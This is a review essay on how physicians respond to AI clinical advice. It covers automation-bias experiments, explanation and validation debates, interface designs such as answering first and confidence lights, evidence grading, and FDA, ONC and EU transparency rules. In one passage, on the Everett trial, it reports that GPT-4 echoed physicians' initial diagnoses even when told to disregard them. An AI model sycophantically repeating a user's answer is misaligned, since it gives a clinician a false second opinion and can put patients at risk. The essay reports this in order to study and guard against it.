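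A physician benefits from supporting information only if she understands it and connects it to her patient. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested this with 32 physicians and 12 versions of one invented patient, a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians chose between a "red" and a "blue" treatment. They first saw a simulated trial in which red always worked better, then a simulated model's predictions for the patient, and then information about the model's quality.

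Physicians were more confident when the model agreed with the trial than when they saw the trial alone. When the model disagreed, most moved towards the treatment it favoured, often before they had seen anything about its training or validation. After reading about these, they rated the model as more reliable, but most could not describe the validation procedures.

Hussain and colleagues interpret the switching as a sign of automation bias, but some of it may have been sensible. In eight of the 12 versions, the patient was too unwell to have qualified for the trial. In four of those eight, the developers had supposedly trained the model on similar patients, so its predictions could have been more relevant than the trial's results. In the other four, the patient also had kidney disease and the training data included nobody like him, so neither the model nor the trial was a good guide. Since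 the researchers invented all the data, no treatment was objectively right, and the study can't show how many of the switches were mistakes.

The physicians' poor recall is more worrying. They may have understood the validation when they read about it and then forgotten the details. But if they responded only to the fact that someone had validated the model, the information influenced them the way a reference list influences readers who never open it. A physician can't use the validation to decide when to rely on her own judgment unless she knows which patients it covered.

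Physicians say that this kind of evidence matters. In the 2023 prescribing study, intensive-care doctors rated the importance of randomised trials for their use of an AI system at 3.33 out of 5, and observational evidence at 3.01. But their ratings of explanations had not predicted what they did, and these ratings might not either.

### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that explanations are unlikely to give clinicians justified trust in individual decisions, make a model's reasoning transparent or reduce bias. They worried that plausible explanations would falsely reassure users, and considered thorough validation a more direct way to make a model safe. A model that has proved accurate on a hospital's own patients can be worth following even if nobody can explain its predictions,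 just as some drugs are worth prescribing even though doctors don't understand how they work.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published in Science the same year, makes the related argument that most explanations come from a second calculation, which tries to account for an opaque model's output after that model has made its prediction. Babic and colleagues call the resulting feeling of insight "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. The objection doesn't apply to models simple enough to read directly, such as a risk score that adds two points for a fever.

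Jabbour's experiment later supported part of this criticism, because even accurate explanations that revealed an obvious fault in the model did little to protect clinicians from wrong advice. The evidence that explanations falsely reassure physicians is weaker. Prinster's boxes led physicians to agree faster with wrong advice, but Jabbour's heat maps did not reduce accuracy and Nagendran's feature lists had almost no effect.

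*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanations against these criticisms. A strong argument for its position is that validation can miss errors that an explanation would expose. Jenna Wiens, who helped lead the Michigan study, gives the example of records in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on those records could learn that being female lowers the risk. If a hospital then tested the model against records with the same gap, its mistakes would count as correct answers. A feature list showing that "female" consistently lowered the estimate could prompt someone to investigate. Validating the model with heart scans for every test patient would also reveal the problem, but few hospitals have such data.

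The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an article about a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases. An auditor is much more likely than a physician to notice a fault. A physician who sees the bones highlighted on one X-ray may dismiss it as a quirk, but an auditor who sees this on 200 of 500 films has good reason to suspect that the model is inferring the patient's age. Such an audit can find only systematic errors, not the occasional case in which the model looks at the right part of the lung but misreads it.

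## Ways of presenting evidence that may make physicians check it

A physician can't audit 500 films during a consultation, but software can present its advice in a way that prompts her to examine the current case. For example, it can make her give her own answer before showing its advice, or flag the recommendations most likely to be wrong. Such designs take time and can also lead her to reject good advice.

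### Answering before seeing the advice

A physician who reads the AI's recommendation first may never form her own opinion to compare with it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order matters. It randomly assigned 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, to use a customised version of GPT-4 in one of two ways. Twenty-seven pasted a written case into the system and read its diagnoses before giving their own. The other 43 first wrote down their answers using ordinary resources, then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's analysis, and kept or revised their answers. Both groups could see a table showing whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed each diagnosis, with the evidence for and against it.

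Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first with ordinary resources scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the analysis. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance, but physicians who saw the analysis first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. This would be expected if seeing advice early makes physicians defer more, because GPT-4 usually did better than they did. With a weaker AI, the same deference could have lowered their scores.

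The trial can't show whether committing to an answer first protects physicians from wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice. In the second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after physicians read the AI's analysis. The first group has no matching count because its physicians had no earlier answers.

Other studies suggest that any protection physicians get against wrong advice by answering first is limited. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before seeing the AI's answer, then accepted that answer in 79.2% of 499 disagreements. The published counts imply that when a clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the clinician kept the right answer between 59% and 72% of the time. The physicians who used CORA also answered first,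 and they kept 64.6% of their right answers when the AI was wrong. Neither study had a group that saw the advice first, so answering first may still have helped somewhat.

Looking at a case a second time doesn't guarantee that a physician will check the AI's advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms with AI. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, but when they changed only their confidence, it was mostly because they trusted the AI more than their own judgment.

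When the physician answers first, the AI's judgment can also become less independent. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, but 3% when the AI had. GPT-4 was sometimes influenced even when instructed to disregard the physician's answers. A physician who wrongly suspects pneumonia could therefore receive a second opinion that repeats her mistake. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* proposes recording both judgments before either side sees the other's, but presents this only as a hypothesis. Software could do this without extra work for the physician by analysing the case without her input and withholding the result until she has entered her answer.

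Physicians who answered first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's analysis first. Chance could explain that difference, but it was 92 seconds among physicians who followed the instructions. Over ten cases, answering first would add roughly 10 to 15 minutes.

The earlier trial by Goh and colleagues used the same cases and found almost no benefit from a language model. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the improvement in their own trial. A simpler explanation is that their procedure had physicians paste in the whole case, so the results didn't depend on physicians asking a good question. Their participants also had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

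### Prompts that interrupt quick acceptance

A *cognitive forcing function* makes people stop and think at the moment of decision. Hospitals used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose long before language models. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 members of the public. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the right ingredient. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

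| Outcome | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the designs that forced people to think raised accuracy more than threefold, though people still did far worse than those without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. If both effects stayed the same size whatever the AI's accuracy, forcing would improve decisions overall only when the AI was right less than about 80% of the time. This rough estimate suggests that forcing is most useful with a mediocre AI.

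Chance could explain the differences among the three forcing designs, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a simple delay. Participants who did well when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. A company that chose its interface by user satisfaction could therefore pick the one that protects users least from wrong AI advice.

Forcing designs have also failed in a clinical task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. AI recommendations biased these judgments, and three forcing designs did not reduce the bias. The designs failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

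The effect of a design may also depend on whether it adds work to accepting advice or to rejecting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. The older systems that made physicians justify every override also added work to rejecting advice.

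### Warning lights for doubtful advice

Software can flag the recommendations physicians should doubt, instead of slowing them down in every case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), after their earlier trial showed that a course on AI was not enough to protect physicians from planted errors. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious, deliberate errors. A control group saw only the recommendations. The other physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light beside each recommendation.

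The trial's registration, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces under the same title, explains how the light works. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average falls below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's accuracy is 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85%, so the light is red.

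Across all six cases, physicians who saw the accuracy figure and the lights scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the display made no difference when the advice was right, it must have added about 15 points when the advice was wrong. If it also made physicians doubt some correct advice, the benefit with wrong advice was even larger. Because the same physicians saw both the accuracy figure and the lights, the trial doesn't show which helped.

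Qazi and colleagues call the display a nudge, but the light also gives physicians new information, a second opinion from other models. The light is useful only if it turns red more often beside wrong advice than right advice. Other models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes they would have made themselves. If all three models make the same mistake about a drug, the light could be green beside a dangerous recommendation. Trials with naturally occurring errors would show how often this happens.

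The light takes only a second or two to read, which is its main advantage over a forced delay. A physician with time to open only two sources in an afternoon could use the lights to choose which two. Unlike selective explanation, the light draws attention to the advice that most needs checking.

### Asking physicians whether the AI is right

The simplest way to prompt physicians to check AI advice is to ask them whether it is right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested this with 20 physicians in Japan. Each physician read 20 cases recorded by AI Monshin, a system that asks patients about their symptoms on a tablet and lists ten possible diagnoses. Physicians had three minutes per case to propose up to three diagnoses of their own. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether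 they thought the correct diagnosis was on the AI's list.

Physicians who answered this question were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for those who didn't. With ten physicians per group, the interval runs from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 13, so chance could explain the difference. The study rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

The physicians' answers suggest why the question didn't help. The correct diagnosis was on the list in half of the cases. Physicians said it was there in 87 of 100 judgments when it was, and in 64 of 100 when it wasn't, so they had some ability to spot faulty lists but missed most of them. The question also gave them no new way to judge the list, because they had no sources to consult and no feedback on earlier cases.

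When physicians judged the list correctly, they made the right diagnosis 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. This doesn't show that judging the AI well leads to better diagnoses, because a physician who already knows the diagnosis can easily see whether it is on the list.

The question may even have raised physicians' trust in the AI. Those who answered it later estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, compared with 45% in the other group, though that difference could also be due to chance. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that asking physicians to judge an AI without an objective indicator may make them overconfident in it.

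### Grading the evidence

On 10 July 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) launched EvidenceGrade, which rates the strength of the research behind its answers. The company built it on GRADE, the method that the World Health Organization and most major guideline developers use to rate evidence.

BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains how experts use GRADE to rate their certainty about each outcome of a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Experts can then lower the rating by one or two levels for each of five problems: flawed studies, imprecise results, conflicting results, indirect evidence, and signs that some studies went unpublished. Suppose several randomised trials find that a drug prevents strokes. If few participants had strokes, the experts might lower the rating to moderate. If all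 the participants were under 65 and the recommendation is for people over 80, they might lower it again, to low. The same trials could still give high certainty about a common side effect.

EvidenceGrade automatically gives an AI answer a letter grade based on the evidence behind it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*, the software first checks whether a question is suitable for grading, then scores the papers it has retrieved for quality, certainty and relevance.

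| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable designs for the question, such as randomised trials, rigorous reviews, well-conducted cohort studies or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable studies with notable limitations, such as modest sample sizes |
| C | Narrative reviews, expert opinion, or better designs with several serious limitations |
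| D | Case reports, preclinical research or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
| U | No grade possible |

TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* instead describes a letter grade for each paper. With a single grade for all the papers, a physician might not notice that the one supporting the most important claim is weak.

An A is not equivalent to "high" certainty under GRADE, because a well-conducted cohort study can earn an A, whereas GRADE starts observational evidence at low. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* discourages modified versions of the method and expects a separate rating for each important outcome, with evidence tables based on systematic reviews. BMJ Best Practice adds that nobody can apply GRADE mechanically, since two people may reasonably rate the same evidence differently. OpenEvidence can fairly reply that formal reviews cover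 only a fraction of the questions physicians ask. A quick approximate grade may be better than none if physicians know it is approximate.

Physicians may also misread the letter grade as a recommendation. Pinotti, a medical librarian, warns that grading schemes differ between sources. When the US Preventive Services Task Force gives a screening test an A, it recommends the test. An EvidenceGrade A describes only the research, so strong trials showing that a drug doesn't work could also get an A.

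Strong research also doesn't guarantee that a source supports the claim or suits the patient. For the woman with high blood pressure who is ten weeks pregnant, the trials of aspirin against pre-eclampsia may be excellent, but the cited passage may not cover when to start. She may also have a bleeding disorder that her physician left out of the question. An A for the trials would not reveal either problem. OpenEvidence assesses how directly the evidence applies to the question, which should catch some mismatches, but it can't account for facts the physician didn't enter. A low grade also doesn't show whether the studies were weak or simply about different patients.

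Separate scores for evidence and answer quality would make it clearer how well supported an answer is. Trip Database's *From GRADE to AskTrip* (2026) describes AskTrip, a question-answering tool that rates the two separately. One answer about salicylic acid scored only 1 for evidence, because the research covered a different concentration and an unrelated condition. It scored 3 for quality, partly because it included a statement that direct evidence was lacking. A physician could use that answer safely if she noticed the statement.

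OpenEvidence calls EvidenceGrade "a starting point" and announced it without an experiment on physicians' decisions. No published study appears to have tested its effect since. A good experiment would show physicians the same wrong answers with an A, with a D and without a letter. If an A made physicians abandon their own right answers more often, the grade would be dangerous in the same way as a persuasive reference list. But if wrong answers usually received low grades, and physicians responded to a D by opening the sources, the grade could save them time and prevent errors.

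### Designs that researchers have barely tested

*Showing contrary evidence.* Software could run a second search for studies and guidelines that disagree with its recommendation. This would address omissions, such as the missing trial in the vitamin D example. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) proposes tools that prompt clinicians to consider contrary evidence and competing hypotheses. But it also notes early research in which some kinds of explanation reduced people's biases and others may have made them worse.

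A model asked for objections can probably produce some to almost any recommendation, right or wrong. If every answer comes with an equally convincing counterargument, the counterarguments won't help physicians identify errors and may lead them to reject more good advice. Contrary evidence would be more informative if the software showed it only when it found a real conflict, such as two current guidelines that recommend different drugs. Physicians would then have extra reading only in those cases.

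Quoting the exact passage behind a claim makes checking faster, and atomic fact-checking already links each claim to a passage. The closest test of how quotations affect decisions is the CORA study. Physicians in that study read highlighted passages, but they often still gave up right answers when a passage seemed to support CORA's wrong one.

The software could mark the parts of a claim that the quotation doesn't support. In the aspirin example, it could highlight "from 12 weeks." The physician could then look up that one detail instead of verifying the whole answer. The marking would have to be reliable, because she would probably stop checking the unmarked parts.

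*Warning that the search found little.* A model can write a fluent answer even when its search has returned nothing that directly answers the question. From a warning such as "no trials in pregnant women found", the physician would know that the answer is based on evidence from other patients or on the model's memory. The warning takes seconds to read, but it may appear so often that physicians learn to ignore it. A warning based on how CORA's search system rated its own evidence would have appeared on more than half of the original exam questions. A warning that names the missing evidence would be harder to ignore than a general one, and the physician would know what to look for elsewhere.

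*Stating what would change the advice.* A recommendation can list the facts about the patient that would reverse it. When o3 wrongly recommended adenosine for the young woman with asthma, the line "avoid adenosine if the patient has asthma" would have let a physician catch the mistake by looking at the chart. This makes checking much easier, because she has to confirm only one fact, which she already has access to. But a model that overlooks the importance of asthma when choosing the drug may also leave it off the list. A physician who finds nothing on the list that applies to her patient could then trust the advice more than she should.

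### What developers ask of their models

Developers' general rules for their models include some similar guidance. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and to take more care when a mistake could have serious consequences. It ranks a confident answer above a hedged one if the answer is right, and below it if the answer is wrong. In a similar document, which it calls a constitution, Anthropic asks its model Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and to be open about its reasoning.

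These rules favour specific warnings over general ones. A citation doesn't identify a particular uncertainty, and neither does a line under every answer telling the physician to verify it with a specialist. To meet the standard, an answer would need a warning such as "the cited trial excluded pregnant women" or "the model inferred the starting date".

Both companies also ask their models not to tell users what they want to hear. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 often repeated the physicians' own diagnoses, so a hospital can't assume that a model will behave as its developer intends. The hospital could run a simple test by submitting the same cases with a right diagnosis, a wrong diagnosis and no diagnosis from the physician, and comparing the answers.

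## Rules that require physicians to be able to review the basis of a recommendation

In the United States, showing physicians the basis of a recommendation can help exempt software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require developers to obtain its clearance or approval before selling a device. Exempt software can reach physicians without the FDA checking whether its recommendations are right.

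### The four criteria

Congress created the exemption in 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, lists four criteria. All four concern what the developer intends the software to do, and the software must meet every one:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
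2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as facts about a patient, published studies or guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

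The first criterion excludes much of the software in the experiments on X-rays, mammograms and skin lesions from the exemption. A program that analyses medical images is a device regardless of any explanation it provides, so adding a heat map can't exempt it. A program that analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor is also a device, but one that uses a single laboratory glucose result may be exempt. Software that gives recommendations to patients isn't exempt either.

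A tool that answers physicians' typed questions from published research is more likely to qualify for the exemption, and whether it does may depend on the fourth criterion. The government can withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but it must first notify the developer and allow time for comment.

### What the FDA asks developers to disclose

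To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information in the software or its labelling:

- *Purpose:* what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients.
- *Inputs:* what medical information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be.
- *Development and validation:* a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies that tested it.
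- *The individual patient:* relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown, such as missing or unexpected data.

For example, if software recommends an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease, it should show when the chart lacks a recent kidney test. The physician would then know to order the test instead of assuming the software had used a recent result.

The FDA also wants developers to identify their sources, including the date or version of a guideline, and to put the information that matters most for the decision first. But the guidance isn't binding, and developers may use another approach that satisfies the statute. Under the four disclosures, a developer should describe how well the software performed in validation studies, but the software doesn't have to reach a minimum accuracy.

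### Two similar tools with different legal status

The FDA illustrates the fourth criterion with two nearly identical tools. One ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient with cancer, and the other ranks authorised treatments for a patient with depression. Both use the patient's diagnosis and demographics to analyse outcomes in a database of clinical studies. Neither tool is for urgent decisions, and the FDA assumes that users of both have the time and training to assess the studies.

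| Information the physician can see | Cancer tool | Depression tool |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports of the studies | Yes | No |
| Which studies best match the patient | Yes | No |
| Warnings and contraindications from the drug label | Yes | No |
| Legal status | Not a device | Device |

The cancer tool also explains how its developers selected the studies and summarises the strength of each, including the number of patients and whether they were randomised.

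Suppose the depression tool ranks a drug first for a 78-year-old man because it worked best in trials of adults under 65. His physician sees only the ranking. With the missing information, she could see that the trials in older people favoured another drug, or that the label warns against the first drug in patients with his heart condition.

However, the depression tool's developer could apparently gain the exemption by adding this information without changing any recommendations. If the database left out a major trial, the physician could read every study on the screen and still not discover the omission.

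A product's link to a journal article may lead to an abstract, with the full paper behind a paywall. The FDA doesn't explain whether such a link makes the full report available.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software. It reissued the new version on 29 January with a minor correction. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

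| Issue | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails, but the FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Urgent decisions | Fail the third criterion | Fail the fourth, because the physician is unlikely to have time to review the basis |
| Automation bias | A reason to prefer several options to one | A reason to make sure that physicians can review the basis |

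Under the new policy, a program may recommend a single option, such as a specific antibiotic, based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes such software as potentially exempt, but the FDA has only said that it doesn't intend to enforce the rules, so it could change this policy without a change in the law. As Covington points out, the FDA also hasn't explained how a developer should determine that only one option is appropriate.

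The old rule seemed to require a list even when only one treatment was suitable, which could make software display inferior ones. According to the law firm Goodwin (2022), the FDA argued in 2022 that automation bias was a particular danger when software gave a single output. Later experiments give this argument mixed support and suggest that a list's content matters more than its length. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses much more often when GPT-4 listed five possibilities than when it gave one. But the medical students in Wuhan handled wrong advice better when they saw two options with probabilities.

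King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* objected that the 2022 version considered urgency and the number of options under the statute's third criterion, which mentions neither. The FDA has now moved urgency to the fourth criterion, where it fits better because a physician can't review evidence she has no time to read. The 6 January version still mentioned urgency under the third criterion in at least one place, which National Law Review suggested might be an oversight. The FDA removed that wording on 29 January.

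The move makes little practical difference, because a program that raises an alarm for sepsis is still a device. The boundary between programs the FDA regulates and those it doesn't also remains unclear. The FDA doesn't intend to regulate one type of program that predicts future heart attacks and strokes from routine information, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted events in the next 24 hours. Many decisions fall between those two examples.

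Cooley criticises the FDA for citing only a 2004 aerospace conference paper as evidence of automation bias. That citation is weak, but the concern is well founded. Later medical experiments, including a trial by Qazi and colleagues that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice, have shown that physicians can do much worse with wrong advice than with good advice. The FDA also claims that urgency increases the bias, but there is less evidence for this.

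Neither version gives much guidance on language models. The 2026 document mentions AI once, as an example of a method that developers might describe, although Covington calls it silent on AI. The document doesn't explain how a chatbot could qualify. The FDA wants physicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, which is straightforward when a program matches a patient to the criteria in a guideline. A language model can write a convincing account of its logic, but that account may not describe how it reached the recommendation.

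### Whether the chance to review is enough

The fourth criterion concerns whether a physician can review the basis of a recommendation. It doesn't require evidence that physicians review it, or that they make better decisions when they do. The FDA mentions usability testing only as something developers may need "in some cases". Such a test could show that physicians understand a display without showing that they reject wrong advice.

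Evidence suggests that people open few references, and heat maps that revealed a model's bias did little to restore clinicians' accuracy. Even when physicians had to rate every passage CORA cited, its wrong answers misled some of them.

An invented example shows how much the exemption depends on physicians' behaviour. Suppose 10 of every 100 recommendations from an exempt tool are wrong. If physicians open the sources for a fifth of its recommendations and catch half of the errors in those, they catch one error and miss nine. If FDA review had instead led the developer to fix three of the ten errors, but left physicians with no sources to check, seven errors would remain. To do as well with the exempt tool, physicians would have to open the sources for 60% of its recommendations.

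Nobody knows the real numbers, and FDA review might prevent fewer errors than this. It could also delay a useful tool or keep it off the market, depriving physicians of its correct advice. A developer could show sources in a regulated tool too, so physicians don't always have to choose between FDA review and visible evidence.

The FDA argues for the rule on the grounds that physicians who understand the basis of a recommendation can rely on their own judgment. Physicians already use textbooks and journals this way, and they can combine what they read with facts about the patient that the software doesn't have. The agency doesn't assume that physicians can always judge a recommendation for themselves, since it excludes urgent decisions and warns developers against information overload.

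Disclosure can also protect patients whose physicians never read it. Librarians, researchers and hospital staff can examine sources and validation results when they have more time. Lotan and colleagues could audit thousands of OpenEvidence's references because the product displays them. If an audit leads a developer to correct an error, later users benefit. The fourth criterion doesn't require such audits, though.

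Critics of the 2022 guidance, including industry lawyers, wanted a broader exemption. According to Covington, they argued that the FDA had held back innovation by imposing conditions without a clear basis in the statute. This objection is reasonable for some of the conditions, but it doesn't show that exempt software is safe or that physicians notice its mistakes.

### Source attributes in electronic health records

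A second US rule required disclosure whether or not a tool was a medical device. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record systems. Providers must use certified technology to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

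In 2024, HTI-1, an ONC rule, required certified systems to give users access to *source attributes*, a standard set of facts about the decision-support tools supplied with them. For tools based on published evidence, these included the bibliographic citation, developer, funding source, and release and revision dates. For predictive tools, they included the intended use, the data used in development, and validation results. People in the industry compared the attributes for predictive tools to a "model card", a short factual summary of an AI model.

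The FDA's four disclosures don't include funding, though a physician might want to know who pays for a tool that recommends drugs. Avvenire reports that OpenEvidence expects to earn $400–500 million from advertisers in 2026. This doesn't show that advertising affects its answers. HTI-1 applied to certified record systems, not to free-standing websites.

In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove the source attributes as part of HTI-5, a much larger deregulation plan. The agency received more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged.

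ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it also revised the decision-support criterion. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the revision eliminates every source-attribute requirement for both evidence-based and predictive tools. The revision also ends the requirement for developers to manage the risks of predictive tools under the certification programme. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, and some provisions follow on 1 January 2027.

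The government estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save more than $1.5 billion in regulatory costs, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). Losing the source attributes may matter little to most physicians, since Hussain and colleagues found that most couldn't describe a model's validation even after reading about it. It may matter more to hospital staff who choose between products. For example, if a sepsis model performed poorly in patients with kidney disease, a standard summary could reveal this before the hospital bought it.

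Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, but a small hospital may have little bargaining power. HTI-5 doesn't change the Cures Act, so developers who want the FDA exemption still have to meet the fourth criterion.

### Transparency and oversight in the EU

In the United States, reviewability can help software avoid device regulation, whereas the EU AI Act requires it of developers whose systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of medical devices, if an outside body must assess the device. Two of the Act's articles deal most directly with how people understand and use a system's output.

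*Article 13* requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the people and organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Developers must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and the human oversight it needs. The instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people where appropriate, and the system's ability to explain its output where applicable. The article doesn't require a cited source beside every recommendation.

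*Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limitations and watch for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system safely.

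Article 14 is broader than the fourth US criterion because it covers the ability to intervene as well as the ability to understand. But a physician who can override a recommendation still needs a reason to doubt it, and awareness of automation bias may not give her one. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, training in critical evaluation was not enough to protect physicians from planted errors. Neither rule requires developers to show that physicians working with the system catch its mistakes.

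The high-risk duties do not apply yet. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, including medical devices. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until August 2028, AI medical devices in the EU must still meet the older Medical Devices Regulation.

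### OpenEvidence's withdrawal from Europe

OpenEvidence left the EU and the UK before any of these high-risk duties applied. In late April 2026, it replaced its search box with a notice citing "regulatory uncertainty regarding the treatment of AI systems", according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU*. Joaquín Rodríguez, a Spanish gastroenterologist, discovered the change while trying to demonstrate the product to a class of doctors (El Español, *La principal IA de ayuda clínica se apaga en la UE*, 2026).

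Some critics of the AI Act treat OpenEvidence's withdrawal as proof that the Act keeps useful tools from doctors. ICT&health's *De EU AI Omnibus snijdt in deadlines, niet in bureaucratie* reports that the Act classes OpenEvidence as high-risk and that the company considers the resulting obligations unrealistic. The Act's high-risk rules for medical devices would apply only if the product counted as a medical device, which depends partly on the purpose its developer claims for it.

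OpenEvidence's withdrawal from the EU and UK is weak evidence against the transparency duties in particular. The company already shows its sources, so it should find those duties easier to meet than many competitors would. According to El Español, it pointed to two open letters in which business leaders complained about inconsistent regulation, data protection and compliance costs. The AI Act also doesn't apply in the UK, so it can't fully explain why the company left both markets.

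Ignacio Hernández Medrano, a neurologist who founded the medical AI company Savana, agrees that Europe should regulate these tools. He told El Español that the problem is certifying software as if it didn't change, and he would prefer continuous monitoring, regular audits and validation with real data. Unlike a description of a tool's sources, monitoring could show whether physicians follow the tool's wrong recommendations.

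Reports conflict on whether OpenEvidence has returned to Europe. *Anthropic, OpenEvidence partner to bring medical AI worldwide*, a Reuters report of 22 September 2026 carried by The Straits Times, describes the product as free to clinicians in the United States and Europe. Mint's *What is OpenEvidence, the ‘ChatGPT for doctors’ valued at $15 billion*, from the same month, mentions only the United States and Canada. In November, Avvenire still described the company as having left the EU and the UK.
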